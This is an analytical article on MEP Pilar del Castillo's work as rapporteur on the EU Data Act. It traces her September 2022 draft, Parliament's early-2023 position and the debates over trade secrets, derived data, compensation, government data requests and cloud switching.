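# Pilar del Castillo on data sharing, trade secrets and industrial data in the EU Data Act

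## The Data Act proposal and del Castillo's role

The Data Act is the European Union's law on who may obtain and use the data that connected products generate. A connected product is a device, such as a watch, tractor or factory machine, that generates data about its use or surroundings and can transmit it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in February 2022. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amended and passed it in late 2023. It has applied since 12 September 2025, according to the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Data act*. Pilar del Castillo Vera, a Spanish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was Parliament's rapporteur, the member who drafts its position on a bill and leads its negotiators.

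### The problem the Commission set out to solve

A modern tractor can record its position, fuel use and engine temperature and send the readings to the manufacturer's server. The farmer who bought the tractor may be unable to see them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) starts from cases like this. The Commission argued that manufacturers, through their control of a product's design, often decide which data it generates and who can access them, although they have no legal right to those data. Without access, the farmer cannot give the readings to an independent mechanic, and a small firm that wants to sell a maintenance service lacks the data it needs. Negotiating for access helps little where a few manufacturers supply a whole sector.

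The law assigns rights and duties to users, data holders and third parties. The user is the person or business that owns, rents or leases the connected product. The data holder is the company, often the manufacturer, that controls the data and must give access to it. A third party is a business, such as a repairer, that the user chooses to share the data with.

The Commission proposed rights to access and use data instead of trying to settle who owns the data. It reasoned that data are a "non-rival" good, meaning that a repairer can use a tractor's readings without leaving any less for the manufacturer, and that an exclusive right for either side would lose that advantage. The Commission also proposed to clarify that the EU's special protection for databases does not cover databases of machine-generated data. Otherwise, a manufacturer might have invoked that protection to deny users access.

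The Commission's public consultation in the summer of 2021 received 449 contributions from 32 countries, about half of them from companies and business associations. Of those who answered, 70% saw a fairness problem with the data from connected products. Among respondents who had run into difficulties with data sharing between businesses, 69% named technical obstacles, 55% outright refusals of access and 44% the abuse of a stronger bargaining position. Because respondents chose to take part, these figures show that the complaint was real but are weak evidence of how common it was.

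Another figure, that 80% of industrial data is never used, was the most widely quoted. SCL's *European Commission proposes new Data Act* (2022) repeated it the day after the proposal came out. It is weaker support for a right of access than it looks, because manufacturers' control is only one possible reason why data goes unused. The Commission also listed missing technical standards, poor documentation of data sets and the cost of building interfaces as barriers, and a right of access does not remove those by itself.

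### The Commission's starting rules

The Commission wanted manufacturers to design products so that users could get the data easily and by default. If users could not get the data directly from the product, the data holder would have to supply it on a simple request, free of charge, without undue delay and, where applicable, continuously and in real time. The user could also tell the data holder to send data of the same quality to a third party.

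The proposal was less clear about which data this covered. Raw data are readings as the product generates them, and derived data are what software calculates from those readings. The Commission meant to exclude derived data because the software may be protected by intellectual property rights. But it stated this exclusion only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles. The articles referred to data "generated by the use of a product" without defining the phrase.

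A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the proposal, a user could obtain data containing trade secrets if all measures needed to keep them confidential were in place. A third party could obtain only those trade secrets it strictly needed for the purpose agreed with the user, and only after agreeing on safeguards with the data holder.

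The Commission gave data holders no explicit right to refuse access to data because they contain trade secrets. But it also wrote in Article 8 that a duty to supply data to a recipient "shall not oblige the disclosure of trade secrets" unless the law provides otherwise, which a manufacturer could read as something close to a right to refuse. The Czech government, which chaired the Council's talks in the second half of 2022, tried to clarify the point. In *EU institutions discuss and amend new rules on access and use of data*, the lawyer Feyo Sickinghe still took the premise to be that companies would have to share trade secrets once the safeguards were in place. Much of the later argument over the law grew out of this ambiguity.

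Under the proposal, users would pay nothing for the data, while third parties would pay the data holder a "reasonable" sum, which the Commission defended as an incentive to keep investing in valuable data. Small and medium-sized third parties would pay no more than the direct cost of supplying the data, which includes copying, transmission and storage but not collection. A manufacturer whose data go mainly to small repair shops would therefore recover none of its spending on sensors from those shops' payments.

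The Commission also proposed business-to-government requests, which are legally binding demands by public bodies for data that companies hold. A public body would have to show an exceptional need for the data, either to respond to, prevent or recover from a public emergency, or to carry out a specific task laid down in law. For a legal task, it would also have to show that it could not get the data in time by other means or that the request would substantially reduce the burden on companies. Companies would supply data for an emergency response free of charge and could otherwise claim their costs plus a reasonable margin. In the consultation, almost all public authorities had wanted action on this kind of sharing, compared with 38% of companies and business associations.

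Finally, the proposal covered cloud switching, which means moving data and applications from one provider to another. The Commission had earlier relied on the industry's voluntary codes of conduct and concluded that they had achieved little. It proposed a maximum notice period of 30 days and a transition of at most 30 more, which a provider could extend to six months if it showed that 30 days was technically unfeasible. Providers could charge no more than their costs for switching, and nothing after three years. Providers of basic computing infrastructure would also have to ensure "functional equivalence", meaning that a customer's service would work at a comparable level after the move.

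Manufacturers got some protection for their investment in return. Neither the user nor a third party could use the data to develop a product that competes with the one the data came from. The largest online platforms, designated "gatekeepers" under EU competition rules, could not receive data as third parties. The access rules did not cover products from micro and small enterprises. But a data holder could use non-personal data from a product only under a contract with the user, which would have been a change for manufacturers used to treating that data as their own.

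### Del Castillo and the case for industrial data

Del Castillo had worked on digital legislation for nearly two decades before she took on the Data Act. She was Spain's minister of education and culture from 2000 to 2004, then entered the European Parliament in 2004 and sat on its Committee on Industry, Research and Energy. TU Wien's *Pilar del Castillo*, a biographical profile, lists her as rapporteur on the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms law, on the Telecoms Single Market Regulation and on the regulation governing BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators. She also wrote Parliament's reports on a European cloud computing strategy and on the 2015.eu digital agenda. Telecoms law has long dealt with how far network owners must open their networks to competitors, and at what price, which is much like the question in the Data Act.

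Del Castillo also worked on industrial policy in the 2019–2024 Parliament, including the laws on chips, critical raw materials and net-zero industry, according to *MEP Pilar del Castillo Vera*, a speaker profile from Eurogas, the European gas industry's association. The industry committee, which was responsible for the Data Act, appointed her rapporteur in March 2022, a month after the proposal.

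Del Castillo's fullest argument for the law in her own words is *The data act*, an article for the Brussels policy magazine The European Files. She presented industrial data as a competitive asset that Europe needed to use. She argued that most data would soon come from connected things, and that easy access to that data would improve existing business models and make new ones possible. She said industrial investment was more dynamic in the United States than in Europe, and that the Inflation Reduction Act, a large package of subsidies for clean industry, would widen the gap.

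The Commission had described its aim as fairness in how the value of data is divided. Del Castillo put competitiveness first, and did so again in the plenary debate of 14 March 2023, when she summed up the Data Act as "competitiveness and innovation" (European Parliament, 2023). Competitiveness can support either side, because the manufacturer that wants to guard its data and the repairer that wants to use them are often both European. The article does not estimate the gain or give an example of a company held back by lack of access. It assumes that wider access will create more value than is lost when manufacturers have less incentive to collect data.

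Del Castillo wrote that users must be able to access and share the data, and that the hard part was achieving this without considerable new costs and legal uncertainty. She called the proposal a step in the right direction with important shortcomings, the first being its undefined scope. She thought the law should cover raw data and "prepared" data, meaning data cleaned and transformed to make them usable, but not insights that would put intellectual property or trade secrets at risk. She also wanted to know exactly who must give the user access when several companies along a supply chain hold parts of the data. Because the same rules would apply to every sector, she wanted definitions flexible enough to fit all of them but clear enough for companies to rely on.

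The article is undated, but it mentions the Inflation Reduction Act, which became law in August 2022, and del Castillo wrote it before negotiations on the Data Act ended in a deal in June 2023. It may have appeared in The European Files' *Accelerate the green and sovereign digital transition in Europe* (2023), a February issue with contributions from several other members of Parliament. The exact month hardly matters for her view on scope, which was much the same in October 2022. Agence Europe's *Pilar del Castillo gives update on data* reports that she told the industry committee on 26 October that the Act should cover raw and pre-processed data but not data that software has derived.

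### What a rapporteur controls

A rapporteur writes the first draft of Parliament's position, which is the starting point for debate. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill for it. Del Castillo had six shadow rapporteurs to work with, including the Socialist Miapetra Kumpula-Natri and Elena Kountoura of the Left. Members table amendments, and the rapporteur negotiates compromise wording to win enough votes in committee and then in the full Parliament. The rapporteur then leads Parliament's team in the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text.

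Del Castillo was responsible for drafting only part of the bill. The title page of the European Parliament (2022) draft report of 14 September lists the internal market, legal affairs and civil liberties committees as "associated" with her own. Where an associated committee has exclusive competence over a provision, it writes the amendments and the lead committee accepts them without a vote. Parliament's committee chairs recommended how to divide the Data Act among the committees on 20 June 2022, and the leaders of the political groups modified that division ten days later.

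The chapter on cloud switching went to the internal market committee, with the Polish conservative Adam Bielan as its rapporteur. Its members held a debate, mostly about the cloud chapter, on the same October day that del Castillo explained the law's scope to the industry committee, Agence Europe reported. According to Sickinghe, Bielan opposed the Commission's plan to make providers ensure functional equivalence. That position was his rather than del Castillo's. The civil liberties committee handled personal data under Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, which at least partly explains why del Castillo's own texts have little on privacy.

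This affects how strong each document is as evidence of her views. Her draft report is the best evidence of what she wanted. Its left column contains the Commission's wording, and its right column contains her amendments, some with a short justification. She wrote even these amendments with a majority in mind. Her speeches and the magazine article are also her own, but they are advocacy and are clearer about her aims than about legal wording. The European Parliament (2023) compromise amendment of 7 February belongs to five political groups, and the European Parliament (2023) committee report of 28 February is also a collective text, although her name is on the cover of both. The final law is weaker evidence of her views because the Council also had to agree to it.

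Comparing the versions sometimes shows who proposed a passage. In her draft of the second recital, del Castillo added a clause about Europe's strong position in manufacturing, industrial software and robotics, and it reappears almost word for word in the February compromise. The compromise also adds two recitals that she had not proposed in September. They concern "data literacy", the skills people need to understand and use their data.

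## The draft report of September 2022

Del Castillo's draft report of 14 September 2022 contains 94 amendments to the Commission's text and a four-page explanatory statement. In the statement, she combined the user's right of access with a warning that good industrial data would be easy to access only if all stakeholders broadly supported the law. The amendments follow both ideas by keeping and spelling out the right of access and reducing what many companies would have to do.

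### Access to data

The Commission's articles had left unclear which data users could claim. Del Castillo specified this in Articles 3, 4 and 5. Data holders would supply data in the form the product generated, with only the changes needed to make them usable. They would also supply the metadata needed to interpret the readings, such as the unit and time of a temperature measurement. The user would pay nothing. Del Castillo kept the explicit exclusion of derived data in the recitals, but her wording in the articles also suggested it. She left out heavily processed data partly to protect companies' past investment.

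She also limited the duty to data that the data holder can access. Under her version of recital 19, users would have no claim to readings that a product's design keeps inside one component, and manufacturers would not have to add storage if the cost was out of proportion to the expected use. That is reasonable for a sensor that takes thousands of readings a second and discards them. But because manufacturers design the products, they would keep some control over how much data users could claim, which was part of the problem the Commission had described. In the same recital, del Castillo changed "many" to "some" in the statement that manufacturers often have this control in many sectors.

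She gave her best-known example of how the law would work later, on 9 February 2023, the day the industry committee voted on her report. In the EPP Group's *New rules a "game-changer" for data economy* (2023), she said that a farmer with access to the data from a tractor or irrigation system would have more possibilities to innovate in managing resources.

Under her September draft, the farmer would get the tractor's fuel use, position and engine temperature free of charge, and could have the manufacturer send them to an independent mechanic. The farmer would not get a forecast by the manufacturer's software of when the gearbox will fail, because that is derived data. The law would not cover data from a prototype tractor. If the farmer used the tractor to help a company test a fertiliser before its launch, their agreement would determine what the farmer could do with the test data.

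A fault code is harder to classify. The tractor's computer works it out from several sensors, so it is both data in the form the product generates and data that software has calculated. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, explained in its position paper of 7 October, *Giving consumers control of their data* (2022), that a repairer may be unable to diagnose a fault from raw data alone. It wanted the law to cover data processed on the device, such as a car's history of automatic braking. BEUC was criticising the Commission's text, but del Castillo's draft kept the exclusion BEUC objected to.

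Unlike BEUC, Orgalim (2022), which represents Europe's technology industries, argued in May that the more a company has processed data, the more likely the data are to expose trade secrets, and that the law should cover only raw data. Del Castillo's draft was closer to Orgalim's position than to BEUC's. Her magazine article comes closest to answering both groups by distinguishing prepared from derived data, but this distinction does not settle how to treat the fault code.

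BEUC also complained that the Commission had banned third parties, but not data holders, from using "dark patterns", interface designs that trick people into choices they do not want. Three weeks earlier, Del Castillo had proposed extending the ban to data holders. Under her new Article 4(2a), data holders could not coerce, deceive or manipulate users to keep them from exercising their access rights. But she used the Commission's wording for third parties, which BEUC considered weak because consumers might have to prove intent.

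Del Castillo and the consumer side disagreed most over company size. Del Castillo extended the Commission's exemption for micro and small manufacturers to medium-sized ones, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, unless they had ties to a larger company. The farmer would have none of the access rights described above if a medium-sized firm had built the tractor. She argued that new design obligations could overburden these firms, but her exemption also freed them from handing over data they already held.

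Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms in standard-setting, welcomed the change in a statement of 26 October, *Parliament report as a positive step towards SME-friendly data policy*. It expected medium-sized firms to put the resources they saved into better products. BEUC wanted to delete even the Commission's narrower exemption. It argued that consumers would get virtually none of the law's benefits from a small company's device and might buy it without knowing about the exemption. Del Castillo's point about design costs does not answer that objection.

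### Trade secrets

Del Castillo's clearest statement on trade secrets is in her rewritten recital 28. It would let data holders require users and third parties to keep trade secrets confidential, including by technical means. Data holders could not refuse a request for access on the ground that the data contained trade secrets, "since this would undermine the main objective of this Regulation". She presented this as support for the Commission's approach, but the Commission had not ruled out refusal so plainly.

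Del Castillo did not repeat the ban on refusal in a binding article, but she amended the ambiguous Article 8(6). Her amendment made clear that the specific rules on sharing trade secrets with users and third parties take precedence over the article's general protection against disclosure.

Her explanatory statement gives the further reason that the EU's definition of a trade secret derives from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and that the EU would not review it before 2025. Del Castillo did not want the duty to give access to become meaningless. She seems to have reasoned that many kinds of machine data could meet the definition, so a right to refuse access on that basis might cover much of the data users wanted.

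In place of a right to refuse, she offered manufacturers stronger safeguards:

- Under Article 4(3), the necessary confidentiality measures had to be in place before disclosure.
- Under Article 11, a third party that lied to get data, exploited gaps in the data holder's security or used the data for an unauthorised purpose would have to erase them at the data holder's request. Del Castillo named the development of a competing product as one such purpose, and required the third party to tell the user what had happened.
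- Her narrower scope would keep derived data and prototypes out of the access rules altogether.

A company that builds packaging machines, for example, might fear that pressure readings will reveal how it tunes them. If a customer asked it to send the readings to a maintenance firm that also works for a rival, the company could insist on a confidentiality agreement first. If the maintenance firm then passed the readings on, the company could demand that the firm erase them. But it would first have to discover the leak, and the rival would still know what it had learned from the readings. The erasure duty also applied only to data recipients, a term that excludes the user, so it would not cover a customer who leaked the readings directly. The safeguards therefore deal better with misuse by an identifiable business partner than with the loss of the secret itself.

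The draft also put users at a disadvantage because it set no procedure or deadline for resolving disputes over confidentiality measures. A manufacturer could delay access by holding out for strict terms, without formally refusing it.

On 17 January 2023, the industry associations BusinessEurope and Orgalim attacked this whole approach in *Underestimating the Data Act's impact on trade secrets' protection will undermine European industrial competitiveness* (2023). They called non-disclosure agreements and technical measures a weak foundation. They also objected to imposing the duty first and evaluating it two years after it took effect, arguing that Europe could not easily undo the damage. They criticised Parliament's amendments in general and did not name del Castillo.

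The point about irreversibility is strong, and her safeguards do not remove it. The evidence in the statement is weaker. The associations gave no example of a company that had lost a secret through a comparable duty to share data. They quoted a study published by the Commission that warned against legislating too soon, but the quoted passage was mainly about clarifying what qualifies as a trade secret. Del Castillo came closest to replying in the February party statement, where she said that liability and transparency rules had to ensure respect for trade secrets.

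She did not have the final say within Parliament either. BusinessEurope and Orgalim described the Legal Affairs Committee as exclusively responsible for the trade-secret provisions on access and sharing. According to Agence Europe's *Timetable, portability and business secrecy, MEPs take stock of challenges of Data Act*, that committee had begun work on 5 September after long negotiations over its powers, with the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco as rapporteur. Recital 28 therefore does not reliably indicate what Parliament would adopt.

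Del Castillo also removed the recital's opening principle, which was that users should be free to use the data for any lawful purpose, including by giving them to a repairer that competes with the data holder. Her version starts with respect for trade secrets and intellectual property. In her short justification, she mentions only a clarification of trade-secret protection and does not explain the cut. The cut may have had little practical effect, because the articles still gave users the right to share data, but a court would have had one less sentence to support a broad reading of that right.

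### Compensation and investment

Third parties would still pay data holders "reasonable" compensation. In recital 42, del Castillo added that this "could be related to the share of expected profit". She did not specify whose profit or how large a share. If she meant the third party's profit, a large repair chain that expected a €100,000 profit from tractor data might owe the manufacturer a percentage of that sum, even if sending the data cost almost nothing.

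This would give manufacturers more reason to invest in sensors, because they could earn more than the cost of supplying the data. It would also make independent repair more expensive, and the two sides could disagree about the forecast. It fits poorly with a sentence del Castillo kept in the same recital, according to which compensation is not a payment for the data themselves, because a share of profit rises with the value of the data, much as a price would. Small and medium-sized third parties would still pay only the direct cost, unless they had ties to a larger company.

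Other amendments also favoured data holders. The Commission's proposal allowed other EU or national laws to lower or abolish compensation, and del Castillo deleted that clause because she wanted consistent rules across sectors. If a third party complained of discriminatory terms, the data holder would have to supply information promptly but would no longer carry the full burden of proof. She also confirmed that manufacturers could still contract to supply product data to gatekeepers.

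These amendments serve del Castillo's aim of avoiding considerable new costs, at least for manufacturers, though a large independent service company could pay more.

### Government requests

Del Castillo accepted that public bodies should be able to demand company data, and she cited the pandemic as proof that such data could help. She objected that the Commission's concept of exceptional circumstances covered too many situations in which companies would have to supply data "free of charge". This objection overstates her disagreement with the Commission, which had also made data free only for responding to an emergency. She kept that rule and changed the price in all other cases.

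Del Castillo's draft turned the Commission's cap on compensation, which was costs plus a reasonable margin, into a minimum. Suppose a company spends €10,000 preparing data for recovery work after a flood, and a reasonable margin is €1,000. The company could claim up to €11,000 under the Commission's proposal and at least that much under her draft, limited only by the requirement that the payment be "fair".

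She also narrowed the grounds on which public bodies could request data. A public emergency would have to arise suddenly, and they could request data to prevent one only if it was imminent. Requests would need a time limit and could not cover data that the public sector already had. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt, because they might lack the staff and technology to comply.

The Commission had wanted requests to concern non-personal data "insofar as possible". Del Castillo excluded personal data and data under professional secrecy entirely, although elsewhere in the draft she described the chapter as having only "a focus" on non-personal data. She kept the cost of anonymisation among the expenses a company could recover, so she probably expected companies to anonymise personal data before sharing it. That fits her example in the February party statement of anonymised location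 data from mobile networks, used to analyse the spread of COVID-19. Anonymised data would not help with a task such as contact tracing, which needs records of individuals.

In return, public bodies would have to tell the company how they had processed its data within three months of receiving them. Del Castillo meant this rule to discourage excessive requests. Public bodies would also have to tell the company about any cybersecurity incident affecting the data, and would be liable for damages from a breach if they had not put proper protections in place. Member states would have to prevent several authorities from sending separate requests to the same company, and inform the Commission of each request within 24 hours.

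The think tank Open Future had asked for almost the reverse in May. Its policy brief *Public data commons* (2022) argued that the Commission's proposal was already too narrow because it covered only emergencies and exceptional need. The brief proposed a European body that would receive company data and make them available for public-interest purposes. Del Castillo did not respond to this plan in her draft. She argued generally that fair payment would encourage companies to take part in the data market. That argument addresses the price of the data but leaves open which public purposes justify a request.

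### Cloud switching

Del Castillo wrote that she had not focused on the cloud chapter because it belonged to another committee, but amendments 87 to 89 change the chapter. Two of them favour cloud providers.

The Commission wanted providers to remove all commercial, technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching. Del Castillo limited this to "significant" obstacles, so that customers could not object to every configuration detail. She did not define the word, which left room for dispute over which obstacles a provider could keep. She also removed the six-month limit on switches that a provider could not complete within the normal 30 days. She argued that six months might be unrealistic for a company moving a fully integrated platform for connected products.

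That may be true of some industrial systems, but she proposed no other limit. A provider would still have to explain the delay in a detailed report within seven working days of the request, keep the service running and propose a new date. A customer who thought the new date was too late would have had no fixed deadline to cite. The remaining amendment helped customers a little by requiring switching contracts to be "simple and conspicuous".

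### The committee debate of 26 October 2022

The industry committee debated the draft for less than an hour on the morning of 26 October. Thirteen other members and a Commission official spoke, according to the European Parliament's *Processo verbale* (2022), the Italian-language minutes of the meeting. Del Castillo defended her position on scope and said that several points, including interoperability, still needed work.

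Del Castillo's reported position on government requests differs from her draft. *Pilar del Castillo gives update on data covered by scope of Data Act*, Mangin's Agence Europe account of the debate, says she wanted companies to receive at least their costs when they shared data during major events or crises. Under her draft, companies would provide data for free when it was needed to respond to a public emergency. She may have been moving towards payment in every case, or the short news report may have merged two categories that she treated separately. The written amendment is safer evidence of her position than the news report.

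Del Castillo's exemption for medium-sized manufacturers was in question from the first debate. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, the Socialist shadow rapporteur, warned that the exemptions would be hard to define, especially the one based on company size. She also wanted more time to consider which types of data, equipment and companies the law would cover. Like some other members, she thought the text was on the "right track" but needed more work.

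Open Future's *Public hearing on the Data Act* (2022) lists the outside speakers at the public hearing that followed, who came from the manufacturer Bosch, the car-repair alliance AFCAR, BEUC, the Finnish innovation fund Sitra and Barcelona's city council. AFCAR's members depend on data that vehicle manufacturers control, and a city council is the kind of public body that could make a government request for data.

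Members had until 9 November to table amendments. Parltrack's *22 Amendments of François-Xavier BELLAMY related to 2022/0047(COD)* records a proposed addition to recital 28 by Bellamy, a French member of del Castillo's political group, that would let data holders protect trade secrets with strict access protocols and non-disclosure agreements. Damian Boeselager, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, focused on the exchange of machine data between companies, according to Table.Media's *Boeselager* (2022). Most of his amendments concerned the first three chapters, which contain the access rules and the terms on which data holders share data with third parties.

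## Parliament's position of early 2023 and its critics

On 7 February 2023, five political groups backed a compromise on the Data Act: del Castillo's EPP, the Socialists, the liberal Renew Europe group, the Greens and the conservative ECR. The compromise amendment covered the whole law except the parts reserved for other committees, and the industry committee adopted it on 9 February. The committee report of 28 February added those parts, including the cloud chapter. The recitals on scope and trade secrets barely changed in those three weeks.

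In her explanatory statement at the end of the committee report, Del Castillo still proposes exempting medium-sized firms. The articles no longer exempt them, so the statement is an unreliable guide to what Parliament adopted.

### Which data users could claim

Parliament kept del Castillo's basic rule that users would get data in the form the product generated, made usable and accompanied by metadata. It also wrote the exclusion of derived data into Articles 3, 4 and 5. These exempted information derived "by means of complex proprietary algorithms", especially where software combined data from several sensors, unless the user and the data holder agreed otherwise. This favoured data holders because they could rely on a binding article.

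Recital 24b limits the exclusion in users' favour. If software only converts a sensor's signal into a physical quantity such as temperature, pressure or speed, the user can claim the result. It remains unclear whether users can claim a tractor's fault code. Recital 17 lists diagnostics data among the data users can claim, but a manufacturer could argue that its computer derives the code from several sensors using a complex proprietary algorithm.

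Manufacturers would also keep much of their control through product design, because the access right covered only "accessible" data. In recital 24d, Parliament accepted that a manufacturer may have no reason to store the readings that switch on the windscreen wipers. Parliament left it to later sector-specific laws to ensure that repairers get the data they need.

Several other changes helped users. Data holders would have to supply the means to decrypt data, and users would have to be told when a software update reduced the data they could get. Two passages that del Castillo had cut or weakened also returned. Recital 28 again begins with the user's freedom to use the data for any lawful purpose, and recital 19 again refers to manufacturers' control in "many" sectors, where she had written "some".

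Parliament's position went well beyond the Commission's proposal on who may sell the data. Under Article 4, users could share non-personal data with anyone, for free or for payment. Data holders could use the data to improve products or develop new ones if their contract with the user allowed it, but they could not give one customer's data to other companies except to fulfil that contract. For example, a farmer could sell a tractor's readings to a seed company, while the manufacturer could sell only a data set that combined readings from many tractors and did not reveal the individual ones.

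### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Parliament kept del Castillo's bar on refusing access because of trade secrets, but in softer wording. Under recital 28a, "data holders cannot undermine the right of the users to request access" by classifying data as trade secrets. This still rules out a general right to refuse, but "undermine" is vaguer than "refuse", and the bar still appears only in a recital. Parliament also kept her clarification of Article 8(6).

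The main gain for data holders was the power, under Articles 4(3) and 5(8), to "suspend the sharing of data identified as trade secrets" if a user or third party failed to apply the agreed safeguards or undermined confidentiality. The data holder would have to notify the national data coordinator at once and specify the breach. If the other side objected, the coordinator would decide "within a reasonable period of time" whether sharing should resume. The coordinator's office came from the legal affairs committee, as its rapporteur, Ibán García del Blanco, told the plenary.

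This is narrower than a right to refuse, because the data holder must point to a breach and defend its decision to a public authority. But it can cut off the data before the authority rules. If a packaging-machine manufacturer accused a maintenance firm of breaking the access rules, it could withhold the trade-secret data, and the customer might wait weeks for a ruling while the machine stood idle. Like del Castillo, Parliament set no deadline for agreeing on the safeguards.

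The suspension power closed one gap in her safeguards, because it also applied to users who leaked data. The duty to erase misused data still applied only to data recipients. Under Article 11, a data holder with tangible evidence of misuse could also make a recipient disclose how it had used the data and with whom it had shared them, which would help trace a leak.

EUbusiness's (2023) summary of the adopted position presents the changes as a way to stop competitors from using the data to "retro-engineer services or devices". The articles strengthen that protection by barring users and third parties from using the data to learn about a manufacturer's production methods. A third party that built a competing product might also have to stop selling it and destroy the stock. But recital 28 lists reverse engineering among the lawful uses of the data, as long as it complies with the EU's trade secrets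 directive and does not lead to unfair competition or a competing product. A repairer could, for instance, use reverse engineering to keep a machine running after the manufacturer had ended support. Parliament also narrowed the ban for users, who could not develop a product that "directly competes" with the original, while third parties could not develop any competing product.

### Compensation and smaller companies

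Parliament's position left out del Castillo's suggestion that compensation could reflect a share of expected profit. Recital 42a describes a reasonable price as the cost of making the data available plus a margin. The margin could rise if the data holder had invested heavily in collecting the data, and fall if the user's own product had helped generate them. It could also depend on what the recipient did with the data, and could drop to zero if that use did not affect the data holder's business. A large repair chain that competes with the manufacturer's workshops would therefore probably pay more than a university or a weather service. This approach still rewards investment in sensors and avoids a dispute over the chain's profit forecast.

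Small and medium-sized recipients would again pay no more than the direct cost, and Parliament gave non-profit research organisations the same terms. It also restored a clause del Castillo had deleted, which allowed other laws to lower or abolish compensation. If a recipient had reasonable doubts about discrimination, the data holder would have to provide evidence that it had not discriminated. This put back much of the burden of proof that she had lifted and, like the other changes, favoured the companies that receive data.

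The biggest reversal was the removal of del Castillo's exemption for medium-sized companies. Articles 7 and 14 exempted only micro and small companies, as the Commission had proposed. A farmer whose tractor came from a manufacturer with 200 employees would now have the same access rights as a customer of a multinational. Small companies that made products as subcontractors would not be exempt either. Parliament also extended the ban on imposing unfair data-sharing terms to protect companies of any size, whereas the Commission had proposed protecting only small and medium-sized ones.

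### Government requests

Parliament kept most of del Castillo's restrictions on business-to-government requests and added some of its own. A public emergency would have to be officially declared. For other tasks, a public body would have to show that it could not get the data through a voluntary agreement, a purchase or an existing legal duty. Parliament removed the Commission's alternative ground, which allowed requests that would substantially reduce the burden on companies. Each request would go through the data coordinator, who would publish it online.

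Parliament also kept del Castillo's minimum payment for requests outside an emergency response, as "fair remuneration". It dropped the exemption she had proposed for medium-sized companies and her rule that public bodies report within three months on how they had processed the data, although those bodies would have to explain the intended use in their requests.

Parliament limited requests to non-personal data, as del Castillo had proposed, but its text was inconsistent. Under Article 17, a request shall "concern only non-personal data", yet Article 18(5) still required companies to pseudonymise personal data (replace names with codes) if they had to disclose it to meet a request. The drafters seem to have left part of the Commission's system in place by mistake.

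### The cloud chapter

The internal market committee and its rapporteur, Adam Bielan, wrote the rules on cloud switching. The committee gave providers more time than the Commission had proposed, raising the maximum notice period from 30 to 60 days, the normal transition from 30 to 90 days, and the limit for technically difficult cases from six to nine months. Del Castillo had wanted no fixed limit for those cases. Her proposal to cover only "significant" obstacles, rather than all obstacles, was not adopted either.

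Basic infrastructure providers would have to take reasonable measures to help a customer's service work at a comparable level after the move, but would no longer have to ensure that it did. Consumers would pay no switching charges from the day the law entered into force, while businesses could face charges at cost for three more years.

In the plenary debate, Alexandra Geese, a German Green, accused the internal market committee of wrecking an ambitious attempt to open a market that two companies dominate. Bielan defended the committee's approach, arguing that the law had to meet the needs of providers as well as users. The longer deadlines and the weaker duty on infrastructure providers support Geese's complaint, but "wrecking" is too strong because the text still abolished switching charges.

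### The votes and del Castillo's speech

The industry committee adopted the text on 9 February by 59 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions. Six abstentions came from the far-right Identity and Democracy group and three from the Left, including its shadow rapporteur, Elena Kountoura. On 14 March the full Parliament approved it by 500 votes to 23, with 110 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts its position for future inter-institutional negotiations on Data Act*. The European Parliament's record of the vote shows that del Castillo then asked to refer the text back to committee for negotiations with the Council. The vote gave her a mandate for those negotiations but did not complete Parliament's work on the law.

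Her speech that morning appears in the European Parliament's *Duomenų aktas (diskusijos)* (2023), the transcript of the debate. She called data the primary resource of digital technologies and said that the development of the cloud, artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing was "inextricably linked" to the availability of data. As in her magazine article, she presented industrial data as a competitive asset. She said that Europe's share of global manufacturing exports had fallen by nearly 7% since 2004, but that Europe was still in a strong position, which the Data Act could reinforce. Consumers would also gain a say in how their products' data was used, she said, but she summarised the law's purpose as "competitiveness and innovation".

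The point about AI is plausible, since developers need data to train their systems, but del Castillo did not explain how the access rules would provide that data. Recital 29 of the committee report comes closest to an explanation. It describes intermediaries that pool data from many users for machine learning while the users keep control. A single farmer's readings would be of little use for machine learning, so much would depend on whether such intermediaries could persuade enough users to take part.

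Del Castillo supported her economic case with two figures. She attributed to the Commission the claim that 80% of industrial data is underused, but gave no source for the €270 billion in additional GDP that she expected from the law by 2028. Both figures probably come from the Commission's announcement of the proposal in February 2022, which the European Parliament (2023) linked to in its press release on the committee vote. Other speakers used the same numbers more loosely. Alin Mituța of Renew Europe spoke of almost €300 billion and more than two million jobs, and the EPP's Henna Virkkunen said that 80% of industrial data is "never used", a stronger claim than "underused".

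The GDP figure is a forecast. If it accompanied the proposal, it was also based on the Commission's rules, and del Castillo applied it unchanged to Parliament's version, which had a different scope and a new power to suspend access. She gave no example of a company that would benefit, but Christophe Grudler of Renew Europe cited a railway company that uses data from the trains it buys to prevent breakdowns and delays.

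### Boeselager's and Breton's objections

Damian Boeselager, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, praised the new rules on selling data but warned that the law might become a "data suppression act". He said Parliament had given data holders far too many excuses not to share, including trade secrets, security settings, non-compete provisions and complex algorithms.

These four differ a good deal in the committee report:

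- The exclusion for complex algorithms removes data from the access right altogether. Parliament did not define "complex", so the data holder would make the first judgement.
- The trade-secret rules allow a suspension after a breach, subject to review by the data coordinator.
- The security clause in Article 4(1b) requires an agreement between the user and the data holder, and either can ask the coordinator to review the restriction. A consumer might still accept it in standard terms without noticing.
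- The non-compete rules limit what a user or third party can do with the data. They give the data holder no ground to withhold them.

Boeselager was therefore right about algorithms and partly right about trade secrets and security, but he overstated how easily a company could refuse. He had also voted for the text in committee. Kountoura, who had abstained, shared his concern about trade secrets and asked the negotiators to prevent their unjustified use against users. Geert Bourgeois of the ECR had the opposite worry, that companies still lacked legal certainty and enough protection for their secrets.

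Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, objected to limiting government requests to non-personal data. He told Parliament that this would make access considerably harder in a crisis, when even pseudonymised data could help authorities respond quickly. The limit was del Castillo's own, so he was criticising her position as well as Parliament's.

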